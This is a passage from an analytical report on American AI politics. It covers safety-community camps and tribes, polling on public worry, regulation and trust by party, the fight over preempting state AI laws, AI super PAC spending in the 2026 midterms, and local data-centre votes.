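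Max Tegmark, a physicist who helped found the Future of Life Institute, divides people who worry about AI safety into only two camps in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* People in Camp A think superintelligence is inevitable, so their own company or country should build it first and safely. People in Camp B think nobody should race to build it. Members of both camps signed a 2023 statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Tegmark offered the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence to the heads of all the leading American AI companies, and none signed.

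He says Camp A tends to favour voluntary commitments and Camp B tends to favour binding standards like those for medicines. In this report's terms, Camp A combines the race and trust-companies positions, and Camp B combines a ban with trust in government.

Commenters on the post made several objections:

- Some thought that asking people which side they were on would turn a disagreement into a feud. A defender replied that the two groups really do want incompatible things, and that hiding this helps whoever is racing.
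- One proposed a third group, which is unsure whether anyone can stop the race or make superintelligence safe and so wants to fund both efforts. Another commenter called this group "fake" because, in practice, its members end up supporting the race.
- Others distinguished people who never want superintelligence from those who want to wait until it is safe. The usual answer was that both want the same thing for now.
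- An OpenAI employee declined to sign because the statement was vague and a prohibition might drive development into secret.
- Another commenter wanted a global agreement, but thought a relatively responsible developer shouldn't stop alone before there was one.

The last view is the hardest to place in either camp, but the sum above shows why it is coherent. Suppose someone puts *a* and *b* at 0.5 and *d* at 0.2, and thinks a rival is 95% likely to carry on. Pausing alone then has an expected loss of 0.57, which is worse than 0.5 for racing. If a treaty cut *r* to 0.2, the expected loss from pausing would fall to 0.12. With the same beliefs about AI, this person should keep building today and campaign hard for the treaty. It is fair to question the sincerity of a company that holds this view and profits from building, and one can test it by checking whether the company spends money and influence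 on getting the treaty.

Michel Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes* sorts people by community instead. He defines a tribe as people who see AI as more than a product, share core beliefs about it, feel some fellowship and have events, funders or online forums in common. His main tribes are AI safety, AI ethics, the accelerationists who became the "Tech Right" and Trump's populist base. Justen works at a centre that trains AI journalists, and he discloses that it gets money from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a major funder of the safety tribe.

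People in the same one of his tribes can support opposite policies. Some people in AI safety see Anthropic as the careful company that might set a better standard, while others see it as a hypocrite that speeds up what it warns about. Members of different tribes can also want the same policy. Steve Bannon and Senator Elizabeth Warren, who agree on little else, both opposed the 2025 attempt to block state AI laws.

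Justen leaves three groups off his list. He omits academic AI researchers because he thinks they have no strong common vision of AI's future. He doesn't count China hawks as a tribe because nearly everyone in Washington says they want to beat China and uses that to argue for contradictory policies. He also leaves out people who share Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI as a normal technology, because nobody was building a community around it. That may be changing, since Kapoor and colleagues announced a non-profit research organisation based on similar ideas in November 2026.

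Tribes are more useful for predicting whom people will listen to than what they want done, and Justen himself asks readers not to choose one.

### Which positions go together?

One person can hold several positions if each applies to different systems or at different times. A voter might want a treaty against superintelligence, licences for the most capable models below that level, and open weights for weaker ones. The same voter might want chip controls on China until the treaty is in force. These views cover four of the five positions, and the voter could also hold the fifth by trusting companies with ordinary products.

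Chip controls and slower development go together especially well. Hausenloy argues that officials who worry more about AI itself are more inclined to hold China back than to speed America up. In the first example above, where *a* and *b* are 0.1 and *d* is 0.2, someone who thinks China is 60% likely to carry on should race, because pausing has an expected loss of 0.17. If chip controls cut that chance to 30%, the expected loss from pausing would fall to 0.08, making it the better choice. But the controls could instead raise the chance by making China more determined to finish alone.

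A person can also hold the race position and favour government control. The most aggressive plan Hausenloy describes is a "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence, which would have access to the National Security Agency's data. Its supporters would trust their own government to build the technology, but many people who want a regulator would think this project needed regulating more than any other.

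Some of these positions can't be combined. Nobody can publish a model's weights for everyone and also keep them from China, or race to build superintelligence while obeying a ban on it. Someone who favours two conflicting positions has to say which comes first and what would make them switch to the other.

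## Is the public polarised about AI?

Most Americans in both parties worry about AI and want the government to regulate it more, so the public is not polarised on those questions. Democrats generally feel more strongly than Republicans. The parties are further apart on working with other countries, and furthest apart on which politicians to trust.

Much of the evidence dates from September 2026, shortly after Coxon resigned from Anthropic and Amodei called for a slowdown. *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* (Lange, 2026) reports that 69% of the 1,277 adults in a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month had followed the news about the slowdown. Some of the alarm in these polls may therefore fade. But the share of people who thought AI was harming society rose only from 36% in August to 39%, a change no bigger than the poll's margin of error.

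### Worry

In June 2025 the non-partisan Pew Research Center asked 5,023 adults how they felt about the growing use of AI in daily life. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) reports that 51% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans were more concerned than excited. The Democratic share had risen from 31% in 2021 and 46% in 2023, while the Republican share had fallen by nine points since 2023.

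By September 2026 Democrats were more worried than Republicans, at least about the speed of AI development. The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC (AP-NORC) surveyed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. Only 8% thought it was developing too slowly.

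The party gap was 1 point in Pew's survey and 22 points in AP-NORC's, but the surveys asked different questions, so we can't tell how much of that difference comes from people changing their minds. Someone can feel nervous about AI in daily life and still think America is building it at the right speed. A Republican who worries about China has a particular reason to answer that way.

Fear of extinction is also common among both parties' voters. For Politico, the London research firm Public First (not the American super PAC network of the same name) polled 2,064 adults online from 13 to 15 September. Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, including 70% of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters and 60% of Donald Trump's. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore,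 2026) reports that 17% of Americans called the destruction of humanity "almost certain", and that Harris and Trump voters were equally likely to do so.

Quinnipiac University polled 1,202 adults between 24 and 27 September for *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. But 52% worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% worried more about AI agents doing it on their own. The larger group's fear is closer to the misuse debated over open weights than to the loss of control behind the case for a ban.

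### Jobs, and who gains from AI

Worry about jobs is even more common. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 5 October, 84% of registered voters saw AI as a threat to American workers, while 74% saw competition from foreign workers as a threat and 60% saw illegal immigrants as one. These figures come from 商傳媒's *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026), a Taiwanese report on the poll.

A party gap seems to be opening in how much people worry about losing work to AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026) reports a survey of 1,330 adult citizens in February and March. Among those who were employed, 50% of Democrats and 32% of Republicans worried that they would lose their job or some of their hours because of AI.

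In the first quarter of 2026, 30.1% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans in the Gallup Workforce Panel, a survey of American workers, said they often used AI at work. One possible explanation is that Democrats and Republicans do different work. Bloom and Makridis (2026) tested this with the panel's data in *The Politics of AI*. A gap like this can appear even if party has no influence. Suppose 40% of graduates and 20% of other workers use AI often, whichever party they support. If half of Democrats and a quarter of Republicans are graduates, then 30% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans will use it often.

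Bloom and Makridis conclude that the partisan gap in AI use comes mostly from where people work and what skills they have. When they compared workers with the same education, the gap was no longer statistically significant. When they also took occupation and industry into account, Republicans if anything used AI more often than Democrats.

They could not explain fear of job loss in the same way. Through 2025 the two parties were statistically indistinguishable on this, but by early 2026 a gap of 4.2 percentage points had opened. That is much smaller than the 18-point gap in the Annenberg survey, which also asked about lost hours and counted people who were only somewhat worried. The 4.2-point gap appeared in a single quarter and could shrink again. If it lasts, the parties' beliefs about AI are diverging faster than their experience of it.

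In *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, Borwein and colleagues examined the beliefs behind such fears by asking 6,056 Americans and Canadians who they thought would win and lose from AI. They then used latent class analysis, a statistical method that groups people by the pattern of their answers, without the researcher choosing the groups beforehand. For example, two people may both expect AI to change their work, but one thinks it will make their skills more valuable and the other thinks it will replace theirs.

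A significant portion of respondents saw AI as a threat that would harm consumers and replace workers' skills. They tended to prefer policies that delay job losses to policies that help workers adapt, so they might favour limits on automation over retraining. These beliefs also divided voters along party lines, and Borwein and colleagues think politicians could easily use this division.

The survey results give reason to doubt that the public is united on AI. Voters who agree that AI threatens jobs may still disagree about who is to blame and what to do. The survey doesn't show whether people chose a party that matched their view of the economy or took their view of AI from their party.

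### Policy

Most Democrats and most Republicans support regulating AI. In the October Reuters/Ipsos poll, 80% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans wanted stricter government regulation of AI. In the Annenberg survey, 77% of Democrats, 72% of independents and 53% of Republicans thought the government had done too little. In Politico's *Poll* (2026), published in May, only 13% of Trump voters wanted the federal government to stay out and let the market decide, and about three in four wanted either strict rules or broad principles.

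Americans normally divide by party over regulation, but they divide less over regulating AI. In *National AI Toplines* (2025), a November 2025 poll of 2,257 likely voters published by the advocacy group Demand Progress, respondents were asked what worried them more about government regulation of business, and 65% of Democrats but only 25% of Republicans gave the same answer. On the regulation of AI, 71% of Democrats and 62% of Republicans did.

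Slowing development down is popular too. In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% called a slowdown a good thing and 13% a bad one, with the rest unsure or not answering. Pausing divides people more. Politico's September poll offered a choice between pausing, because AI is already good enough, and continuing, because more advanced AI could bring large benefits:

- Harris voters preferred a pause by 58% to 28%.
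- Trump voters preferred it by 44% to 40%, which is close to an even split.

Democrats and Republicans lean opposite ways on whether America should coordinate AI regulation with other countries. Balara (2026), in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, reports a Fox News poll of 1,002 registered voters, run jointly by a Democratic and a Republican firm from 15 to 18 May. Overall, 51% wanted coordination and 49% wanted America to act independently. Six in ten Democrats favoured coordination, while six in ten Republicans favoured acting independently. This split is particularly relevant to the ban position, because many of its supporters think a ban would work only through a treaty.

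In the same poll, 83% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation. The gap between age groups was wider, with 88% of voters aged 65 and over choosing protection, compared with 66% of those under 30. But in the AP-NORC survey, people under 30 were more concerned about the pace of AI than people over 60.

### An experiment in seven countries

Ordinary polls let people support everything that sounds good, but Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, made respondents choose between packages of AI regulation. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each person saw nine pairs of hypothetical proposals, three each for AI in the workplace, policing and warfare, and picked one from each pair.

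The proposals varied at random in three ways. Each aimed to strengthen either "people's safety against AI harms" or technological innovation. Either government authorities or technology firms would develop the rules, and the rules would apply either nationally or internationally. In this design, called a conjoint experiment, the features vary independently, so researchers can work out how much each one changes people's choices.

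People cared most about safety, choosing proposals aimed at it 12 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation. Their preferences for government over firms and for international over national rules were about a quarter as large.

These figures understate the strength of people's preferences, because both proposals in a pair had the same aim about 43% of the time. Among the remaining pairs, safety beat innovation by roughly 60 to 40. By the same calculation, government beat firms by only about 53 to 47. A majority that small could easily disappear if people disliked their government.

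| Country | Safety or innovation? | Government or firms? | National or international? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Safety | Firms, slightly | International |
| China | No significant preference | Government | National |
| Germany | Safety | Government | International |
| India | Safety, modestly | No significant preference | International |
| South Africa | Safety | No significant preference | International |
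| United Kingdom | Safety | Government | International |
| United States | Safety | Government | No clear preference |

Left–right ideology made no difference to any of the three choices, although Lundgren and Tallberg had expected left-leaning people to favour government rules more. People who thought AI was risky, unpredictable or likely to affect them badly cared more about safety. On this evidence, people's views of the technology shape their views of regulation more than their general politics does.

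However, the researchers measured ideology with questions about income equality, public ownership and the government's responsibilities, not party membership, so an American could score near the centre and still follow a party closely. The experiment covered AI used by employers, police and armies, not the release of frontier models. Participants also had to choose some form of regulation, though in a separate question people in all seven countries agreed on average that AI needed it.

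Worry and caution don't stop people from using AI. In Britain, where the preference for safety was among the strongest, about half the public uses AI every week, according to YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI*.

### Priorities

In the AP-NORC survey, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that Democrats and Republicans largely agreed on both. They disagreed more about other goals, with Republicans giving more weight to economic growth and competing with countries like China, and Democrats to limiting environmental harm.

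The share of people who prioritise staying ahead of China depends on what they have to give up. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 69% agreed that staying ahead of China was important, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026), but the question did not require them to give anything up. Slightly under half of AP-NORC's respondents called competition with China extremely or very important.

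Support for staying ahead in AI falls much further when people have to choose between that and careful development. In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% thought it more important to develop AI "safely and responsibly", while 23% chose staying ahead of the rest of the world. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) describes a similar result from a December 2025 Fox News poll, in which eight in ten voters preferred a careful approach and two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China.

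Those questions let people choose caution without thinking about what America might lose. Politico's September poll asked about that tradeoff. Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, quotes its finding that Americans were "split on whether it's acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind" to reduce the risk to humanity. Trump voters were especially likely to want to keep the lead. So the 73% who put safety first probably include many people who would hesitate if they expected China to overtake America.

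AI may still be a low priority for voters. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) describes a September poll of 1,502 registered voters in which AI came last of 13 issues that people cared about. A new group launched by Alex Bores, whose campaign for Congress the AI industry had opposed, sponsored the poll and had no obvious reason to want that result. Axios (2026), by contrast, ranked AI alongside jobs, immigration and climate change as a political issue. Voters can be alarmed by AI when a pollster asks about it and still choose a candidate based on rent or petrol prices.

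### Trust

Neither party has the public's confidence on AI. In the AP-NORC survey, 23% trusted the Democrats to do a better job on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans and 39% trusted neither. Only about half of each party's supporters thought their party would do better.

Other polls suggest a more evenly divided public with firmer views. In a New York Times/Siena poll, 42% of voters trusted Republicans more to handle AI and 40% trusted Democrats more (Rothschild, 2026, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*). In an April poll of 1,001 registered voters by Fox News (2026), Democrats led by 51% to 46%. Both leads were within the margin of error.

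The apparent disagreement is largely due to the answer options the polls offered. AP-NORC let people say that they trusted neither party or both equally, and only 44% named one party, compared with 82% in the Times/Siena poll and 97% in the Fox poll. Many of the people who named a party in those two polls probably had no strong preference on AI and chose the party they usually support.

The New York Times/Siena figures also vary widely by age and sex. Republicans led by 15 points among voters aged 45 to 64 and trailed by 32 among those under 30. They led by 14 points among men and trailed by 6 among women.

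Trust in government depends partly on who runs it. In March 2025, two months after Trump returned to office, Pew asked 3,605 adults whether they trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. 54% of Republicans did, compared with 36% of Democrats. For the European Union, the figures were 33% and 54%, so Democrats were more likely to trust the EU than their own country. Some Democrats may have been judging the administration rather than the idea of regulation, like Ben, the imaginary voter who turned against licensing when Trump's officials took over.

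The partisan gap is much wider when a question names Trump. *Trump and AI* (2026), a results sheet that names no sponsor, covers 1,007 likely voters polled on 15 and 16 September. When asked to choose between safety and innovation, 80% of Democrats and 73% of Republicans put safety first. But 86% of Democrats disapproved of how Trump was handling AI policy, compared with 18% of Republicans.

But only 40% of Republicans approved of his AI policy, compared with 77% who approved of his performance as president. Another 42% were not sure about the policy, so many Republicans could still come to approve or disapprove of it.

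Americans in both parties also distrust AI companies. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the companies' leaders. Demand Progress found that 8% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans trusted AI developers to give safety enough priority.

Views of individual companies are dividing faster. The Axios Harris rankings measure the reputations of America's 100 most visible brands. In 2024 OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats, and by May 2026 the gap was 12 points. The gap also widened for Nvidia, Meta and several other companies, but Anthropic's was only 1 point, even though it had publicly fought the Trump administration. Anthropic ranked 15th overall and OpenAI 68th.

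That makes opinion of OpenAI a clearer case of sorting than opinion on most AI policies. Disliking a company is different from disliking the people who support it, so this isn't affective polarisation. To measure that, researchers would have to ask, for example, how supporters of a pause feel about people who want to build AI faster.

### How much depends on the question

The table sorts the questions by the gap between the parties. The figures are percentages, and the Politico rows compare Harris voters with Trump voters.

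| View | Poll | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | Pew, June 2025 | 51 | 50 | 1 |
| Protecting the public comes before innovation | Fox News, May 2026 | 83 | 77 | 6 |
| Safety comes before innovation | *Trump and AI*, September 2026 | 80 | 73 | 7 |
| At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | Politico, September 2026 | 70 | 60 | 10 |
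| Pause development | Politico, September 2026 | 58 | 44 | 14 |
| Trust the US to regulate AI | Pew, March 2025 | 36 | 54 | 18 |
| Stricter regulation | Reuters/Ipsos, October 2026 | 80 | 61 | 19 |
| AI is developing too fast | AP-NORC, September 2026 | 76 | 54 | 22 |
| The government has done too little | Annenberg, February–March 2026 | 77 | 53 | 24 |
| Limit the building of data centres | Reuters/Ipsos, October 2026 | 69 | 43 | 26 |
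| Harris would have handled AI regulation better than Trump | Annenberg, February–March 2026 | 73 | 8 | 65 |
| Disapprove of Trump's handling of AI policy | *Trump and AI*, September 2026 | 86 | 18 | 68 |

Depending on the question, these polls show the parties agreeing about AI or 68 points apart. The gaps are smallest on questions about feelings and goals, tend to be larger on questions that bring in the government's record or a specific policy, and are by far the largest on the two questions about Trump. The Annenberg survey is especially useful for comparing questions because the same people answered both of its questions. The gap was 24 points on whether government had done too little and 65 on whether Harris would have done better.

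The 65-point gap between the parties on AI regulation was the smallest of the eight issues in that survey, compared with 75 or 76 points on immigration, inflation and the economy. Around 22% of each party thought Harris would have handled AI regulation about the same as Trump, while only 6 or 7% thought so about immigration.

Offering a neutral option also changes results. In March, 65% of Quinnipiac's respondents opposed a new data centre in their community. In the Annenberg survey, which was also in the field that month, only 49% opposed one in their area, but 30% were neutral. Opposition in Quinnipiac's poll had reached 72% by September.

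Advocates' polls need extra care, because a sponsor can choose the questions and decide which answers to publish. The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI safeguards, surveyed 3,969 likely voters in eight states in February. Its *New Polling* (2026) presented the findings as evidence that voters in close contests want guardrails. Bores's group reported that voters in both parties want the public, rather than Silicon Valley billionaires, to decide AI's future, but that wording makes the choice easy. On regulation and distrust of the companies, however, independent pollsters have found much the same as the advocates.

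Most of these gaps are between two majorities on the same side. They could be a sign of sorting, but a single poll can't show whether opinions have moved towards the extremes. To find out, pollsters would have to ask the same detailed questions for years and compare the whole spread of answers.

### Which of the five positions have public support?

Of the five positions' main policies, government regulation has the broadest support, with majorities in both parties. But many people who want regulation don't trust the government to do it well. In Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*, 63% of voters lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly. Support for outside checks is even higher. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. Those people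 might accept a regulator independent of politicians more readily than one that answered to the president.

Many people support a temporary ban, but how many depends on the alternatives offered. When Politico offered only a pause or continued development, 48% chose the pause. When Quinnipiac offered four options, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. Stopping until AI is safe resembles the conditional prohibition in the Statement on Superintelligence and is much weaker than the permanent ban in the Sanders–Casar bill. The division over international coordination suggests that the public would be less likely to support a treaty than a pause.

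Many people, especially Republicans, support the race position as a goal, but only about one person in five puts it ahead of safety when they have to choose in a poll. That group could grow if people came to believe that slowing down meant losing to China.

Trust in companies is mainly an elite position. Few voters trust the industry's leaders, and few Trump voters want government to leave AI to the market. In the May Fox News poll, 54% thought the technology industry should have a great deal of responsibility for AI regulation, slightly more than the 51% who said this of the federal government, but people can hold a company responsible for a problem without trusting it to write the rules. In the seven-country experiment, people with high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs preferred government to firms more strongly than everyone else did. Support for self-regulation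 therefore seems to come from a narrow group of executives, investors and officials, not from well-off people in general.

Open release has the least visible public following. None of the poll questions above mentions model weights, and most voters have probably never had to form an opinion about them. The people arguing over release are mostly developers, researchers and companies that use the models. Open release might appeal to voters who dislike both corporate and government power, but might not appeal to those who fear people misusing AI, who are the larger group in Quinnipiac's poll.

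## How did AI become a party question in the United States?

AI has only partly become a party question. When Congress first voted on who should regulate it, in July 2025, the main fight was among Republicans. By the November 2026 midterms, many Democrats were campaigning against data centres and Trump was dismissing the dangers of AI. But each party still had people on both sides of most AI questions.

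### The vote to keep state laws

In 2025 Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into Trump's main tax and spending bill. In one version, a state that passed such a law would have lost access to $500 million in federal money for broadband and AI infrastructure. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025) reports that the moratorium was the top priority of companies including Microsoft and Meta, and that the White House advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios supported it.

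Four days before the vote, 17 Republican governors (2025) wrote to congressional leaders asking them to remove the moratorium from the bill. They liked the rest of the bill and shared Trump's aim of American dominance in AI. But the moratorium would have suspended state protections for a decade in favour of federal rules that did not yet exist. Arkansas, for example, had just banned sexually explicit AI images of real people, and Utah required companies to tell customers when they were dealing with an AI. The governors also answered the race argument, writing that America "should not sacrifice the health, safety, and prosperity of its people" to beat China.

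Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated a compromise with Ted Cruz that would have cut the moratorium to five years and exempted some state laws. The deal collapsed during the final round of voting, as Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now* reports. Blackburn then joined another Republican and two Democrats in proposing to delete the whole provision. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to delete it, with only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, opposed, according to Reuters' *US Senate strikes AI regulation ban from Trump megabill* (2025).

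Senators agreed less than that margin suggests. Cruz had been bargaining to save the moratorium, yet he must have voted to delete it too, since Tillis was the only holdout. Once the deal had failed, senators who wanted preemption could drop it and try again in another bill. The governors' letter is better evidence of a real split, because its signatories publicly opposed part of a bill that a president of their own party wanted. They weren't defying their voters, since majorities of both parties wanted strict regulation in an April 2025 poll by Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues, reported in *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*.

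### The White House goes around Congress

Republican leaders tried again that autumn to preempt state enforcement of AI laws (Quinlan, 2025). An attempt to put preemption into the annual defence bill failed in early December. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, called the proposal "a terrible provision" (Michigan Public, 2025).

On 11 December Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which targets state AI laws indirectly because a president can't cancel them by order. According to Route Fifty's *Trump signs order targeting ‘cumbersome’ state AI regulation* (2025), the order sets up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, restricts broadband grants to states whose laws the administration objects to, and starts work on a national framework.

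Conservatives had tried to soften the order beforehand, in what people involved called a "family intervention", according to Axios' *MAGA scrambles to influence Trump's AI executive order* (2025). Spencer Cox, the Republican governor of Utah, wanted an order that left state laws alone, and Steve Bannon said that Sacks was misleading the president. Democrats also objected, and one of their senators, Brian Schatz, planned a bill to repeal the order. But Blackburn, who had led the fight against the moratorium in July, now offered to help Trump draft the national framework, according to Axios' *States defiant in face of Trump's AI executive order* (2025).

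The White House had more success with Republican legislatures than with Congress. In March 2026, 50 Republican state lawmakers told Trump they were "deeply concerned" about officials pressing Utah and other states to drop AI safety bills. The Utah bill had already failed by then. Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026) describes how a White House memo against the bill, sent mid-session, confused and divided the bill's supporters. Campaigners for the bill put up billboards attacking Sacks. In Florida, the state Senate passed an AI bill backed by Republican Governor Ron DeSantis, but the state House speaker agreed with the White House and refused to hold a vote.

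Preemption still divided Republicans, but resisting it had become riskier. A Utah legislator who ignores a White House memo is defying the leader of the party, while a senator who votes with 98 others risks very little. Democrats did not face this risk, and Scott Wiener, the author of California's SB 53, promised to fight the order in court. If this continues, Democratic states could end up with AI safety laws and Republican states without them, even if voters in both want much the same thing.

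### Preemption as part of a bargain

The 2025 moratorium would have removed state rules without putting national ones in their place. In 2026 negotiators began to offer national rules in exchange. The draft that Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published in June, seven weeks before they announced the FRONTIER Act, combined federal rules with a three-year preemption of state laws. A safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In September, Senate negotiators were working on a stricter deal, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Their draft would override state AI laws, but it would also let the federal government block unsafe models and legally require AI companies to take reasonable steps to avoid harming people (a duty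 of care).

Some of the Republicans who fought the moratorium could accept a trade like this. DeSantis had complained that Congress wanted to stop states from regulating without a "coherent regulatory scheme" of its own. A strong national law would resolve that complaint, but not the governors' other objection, that states should be free to experiment. A Democrat who likes California's law might also accept preemption if the national rules were at least as strict.

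By mid-September the parties differed in emphasis. *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation* (Touchberry, 2026) found that Democrats generally wanted heavier regulation than Republicans, but that lawmakers disagreed widely within each party. That month Senate Democrats blocked a Republican-led bill, passed by the House, that was meant to protect households from the energy costs of data centres. They thought it didn't go far enough, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs*. Here the parties disagreed over how to pursue an aim that both professed.

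Two weeks later, Republicans were fighting each other again. Cruz single-handedly blocked Blackburn's bill, which would have let people sue over AI-generated deepfakes, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026).

### Who disagrees with whom inside the parties

Kyle Saunders, a political scientist who has written about polarisation with Alan Abramowitz, drew a map of these divisions in May 2026. The table lists some of the people he placed on it in *AIPolitics 18*.

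| | "Pro-AI" | "Anti-AI" |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | The investor Reid Hoffman, Rep. Ritchie Torres, Governor Gavin Newsom of California | Sens. Elizabeth Warren and Bernie Sanders, the former competition regulator Lina Khan, large unions |
| Republicans | David Sacks, Vice President JD Vance, the investors Marc Andreessen and Peter Thiel, Elon Musk | Sens. Josh Hawley and Marsha Blackburn, Steve Bannon, the broadcaster Tucker Carlson |

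People in the right-hand column often sound alike across party lines because they blame the same companies for the same harms, but they agree much less about remedies. As a regulator, Khan tried to stop large technology companies from buying other companies, while Hawley has concentrated on banning TikTok and changing the law that protects websites from lawsuits over what their users post. Sanders and the unions are more concerned about AI replacing workers.

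Pro-AI Republicans have had much more power than pro-AI Democrats because they had direct access to the president. Pro-AI Democrats are a minority trying to change their party's position. One of them is Dave Vorland of the Chamber of Progress, a group whose partners include technology companies. He published a 65-page argument that attacking the industry had driven working-class voters and young men away from the Democrats. He cited a November 2025 poll in which seven of the biggest technology companies had an average net favourability of +34, while "Big Tech" as a category had −2. The figures suggest that "Big Tech" is a worse target than Democrats assumed, but people can like a company's products and still want rules for it.

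Saunders's labels hide some important differences. He counts Alex Bores, a Democratic member of New York's state assembly, as pro-AI because of a plan to share AI's profits with the public. Yet Leading the Future spent millions to keep Bores out of Congress because he had helped write the state's AI safety law. Saunders also counts Musk as pro-AI, but in September Musk backed Amodei's call for a slowdown. Someone who wants AI built under strict rules doesn't clearly fit either label, which may be why Saunders found no good place on the map for Anthropic.

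### What the super PACs spent

Leading the Future began in August 2025 with about $100 million. Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was also among the largest donors. Public First formed some months later to oppose it. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei gave Public First $1 million, and that Anthropic gave millions to a related non-profit on condition that none of the money was spent on elections.

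Sledge traces the networks' strategy of working in both parties to Fairshake, a super PAC that the cryptocurrency industry used in 2024 to reward its friends and punish its opponents, whatever their party. A lobby that needs votes from both parties has a reason to keep its issue from becoming partisan, so these networks may have slowed the division of politicians by party over AI, even while they fought each other.

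Published totals for their spending range from about $50 million to $250 million because they count different things. The largest total, from *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026), combines spending by the crypto and AI industries.

| Amount | Whose spending | Which elections | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50.7 million | Leading the Future and Public First | Primaries only | Sledge |
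| $79 million | All AI super PACs | House and Senate races, whole cycle | Stan |
| About $170 million | Cryptocurrency super PACs | Whole cycle | White |
| $250 million | AI and cryptocurrency super PACs | Whole cycle | White |

These figures are consistent. Subtracting cryptocurrency's $170 million from the combined total leaves about $80 million for AI. The difference between that and Sledge's $50.7 million would be the two networks' general-election spending plus the money from smaller AI groups.

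Claims about the size of the AI industry's losses need the same care. White (2026) reports in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* that by the morning after the election, candidates backed by AI or cryptocurrency money had lost nine of the twelve competitive races with a result, and the super PACs had spent $74.7 million on the losing side. But more than $64 million of that was cryptocurrency money in one Ohio Senate race. Sledge found in late October that only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, so AI companies had little at stake in November.

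### The Bores primary and the South Carolina Senate race

Most of the fight took place in June, in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district. Stan reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge gives a slightly lower total for the two networks, $21.3 million, which is still about two-fifths of their spending on primaries.

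Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future kept out the candidate it opposed, but the winner did not clearly want lighter rules. Public First lost despite spending almost twice as much as Leading the Future. Every candidate was a Democrat, so the most expensive AI contest of the cycle did not involve a choice between the parties.

Sledge thinks the attention this race drew led the industry to keep a lower profile. Leading the Future spent only about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. White describes cryptocurrency groups doing the same, giving modest sums to candidates who are almost certain to win. This rewards loyal politicians and gives the super PAC an impressive record of victories. In October, Sam Altman said AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

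The main exception was South Carolina, where two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on the Republican Senate candidate Darline Graham. White's figure is nearly $4.1 million, perhaps because it covers only the primary runoff and the general election. Graham's Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. The nickname suggests that a Democrat could now attack a Republican over AI money.

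Some advertising on the other side was just as partisan. In the Kansas Senate race, the conservative group Alliance for a Better Future ran an ad that praised AI and warned that Sanders and Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would regulate it for their own benefit. Viewers with no opinion about AI regulation would have learned that two well-known Democrats supported it. The group's side spent only $81,000 on the race, and the Democrat won.

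### Data centres on the ballot

*Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026* (McCauley, 2026) reports that voters chose to limit development in 46 of the 47 local data-centre measures decided that year by 13 November. The more familiar figure of 40 out of 41 covers only the votes held on 3 November. McCauley lists four more measures for December, in Arkansas, Maine and North Dakota.

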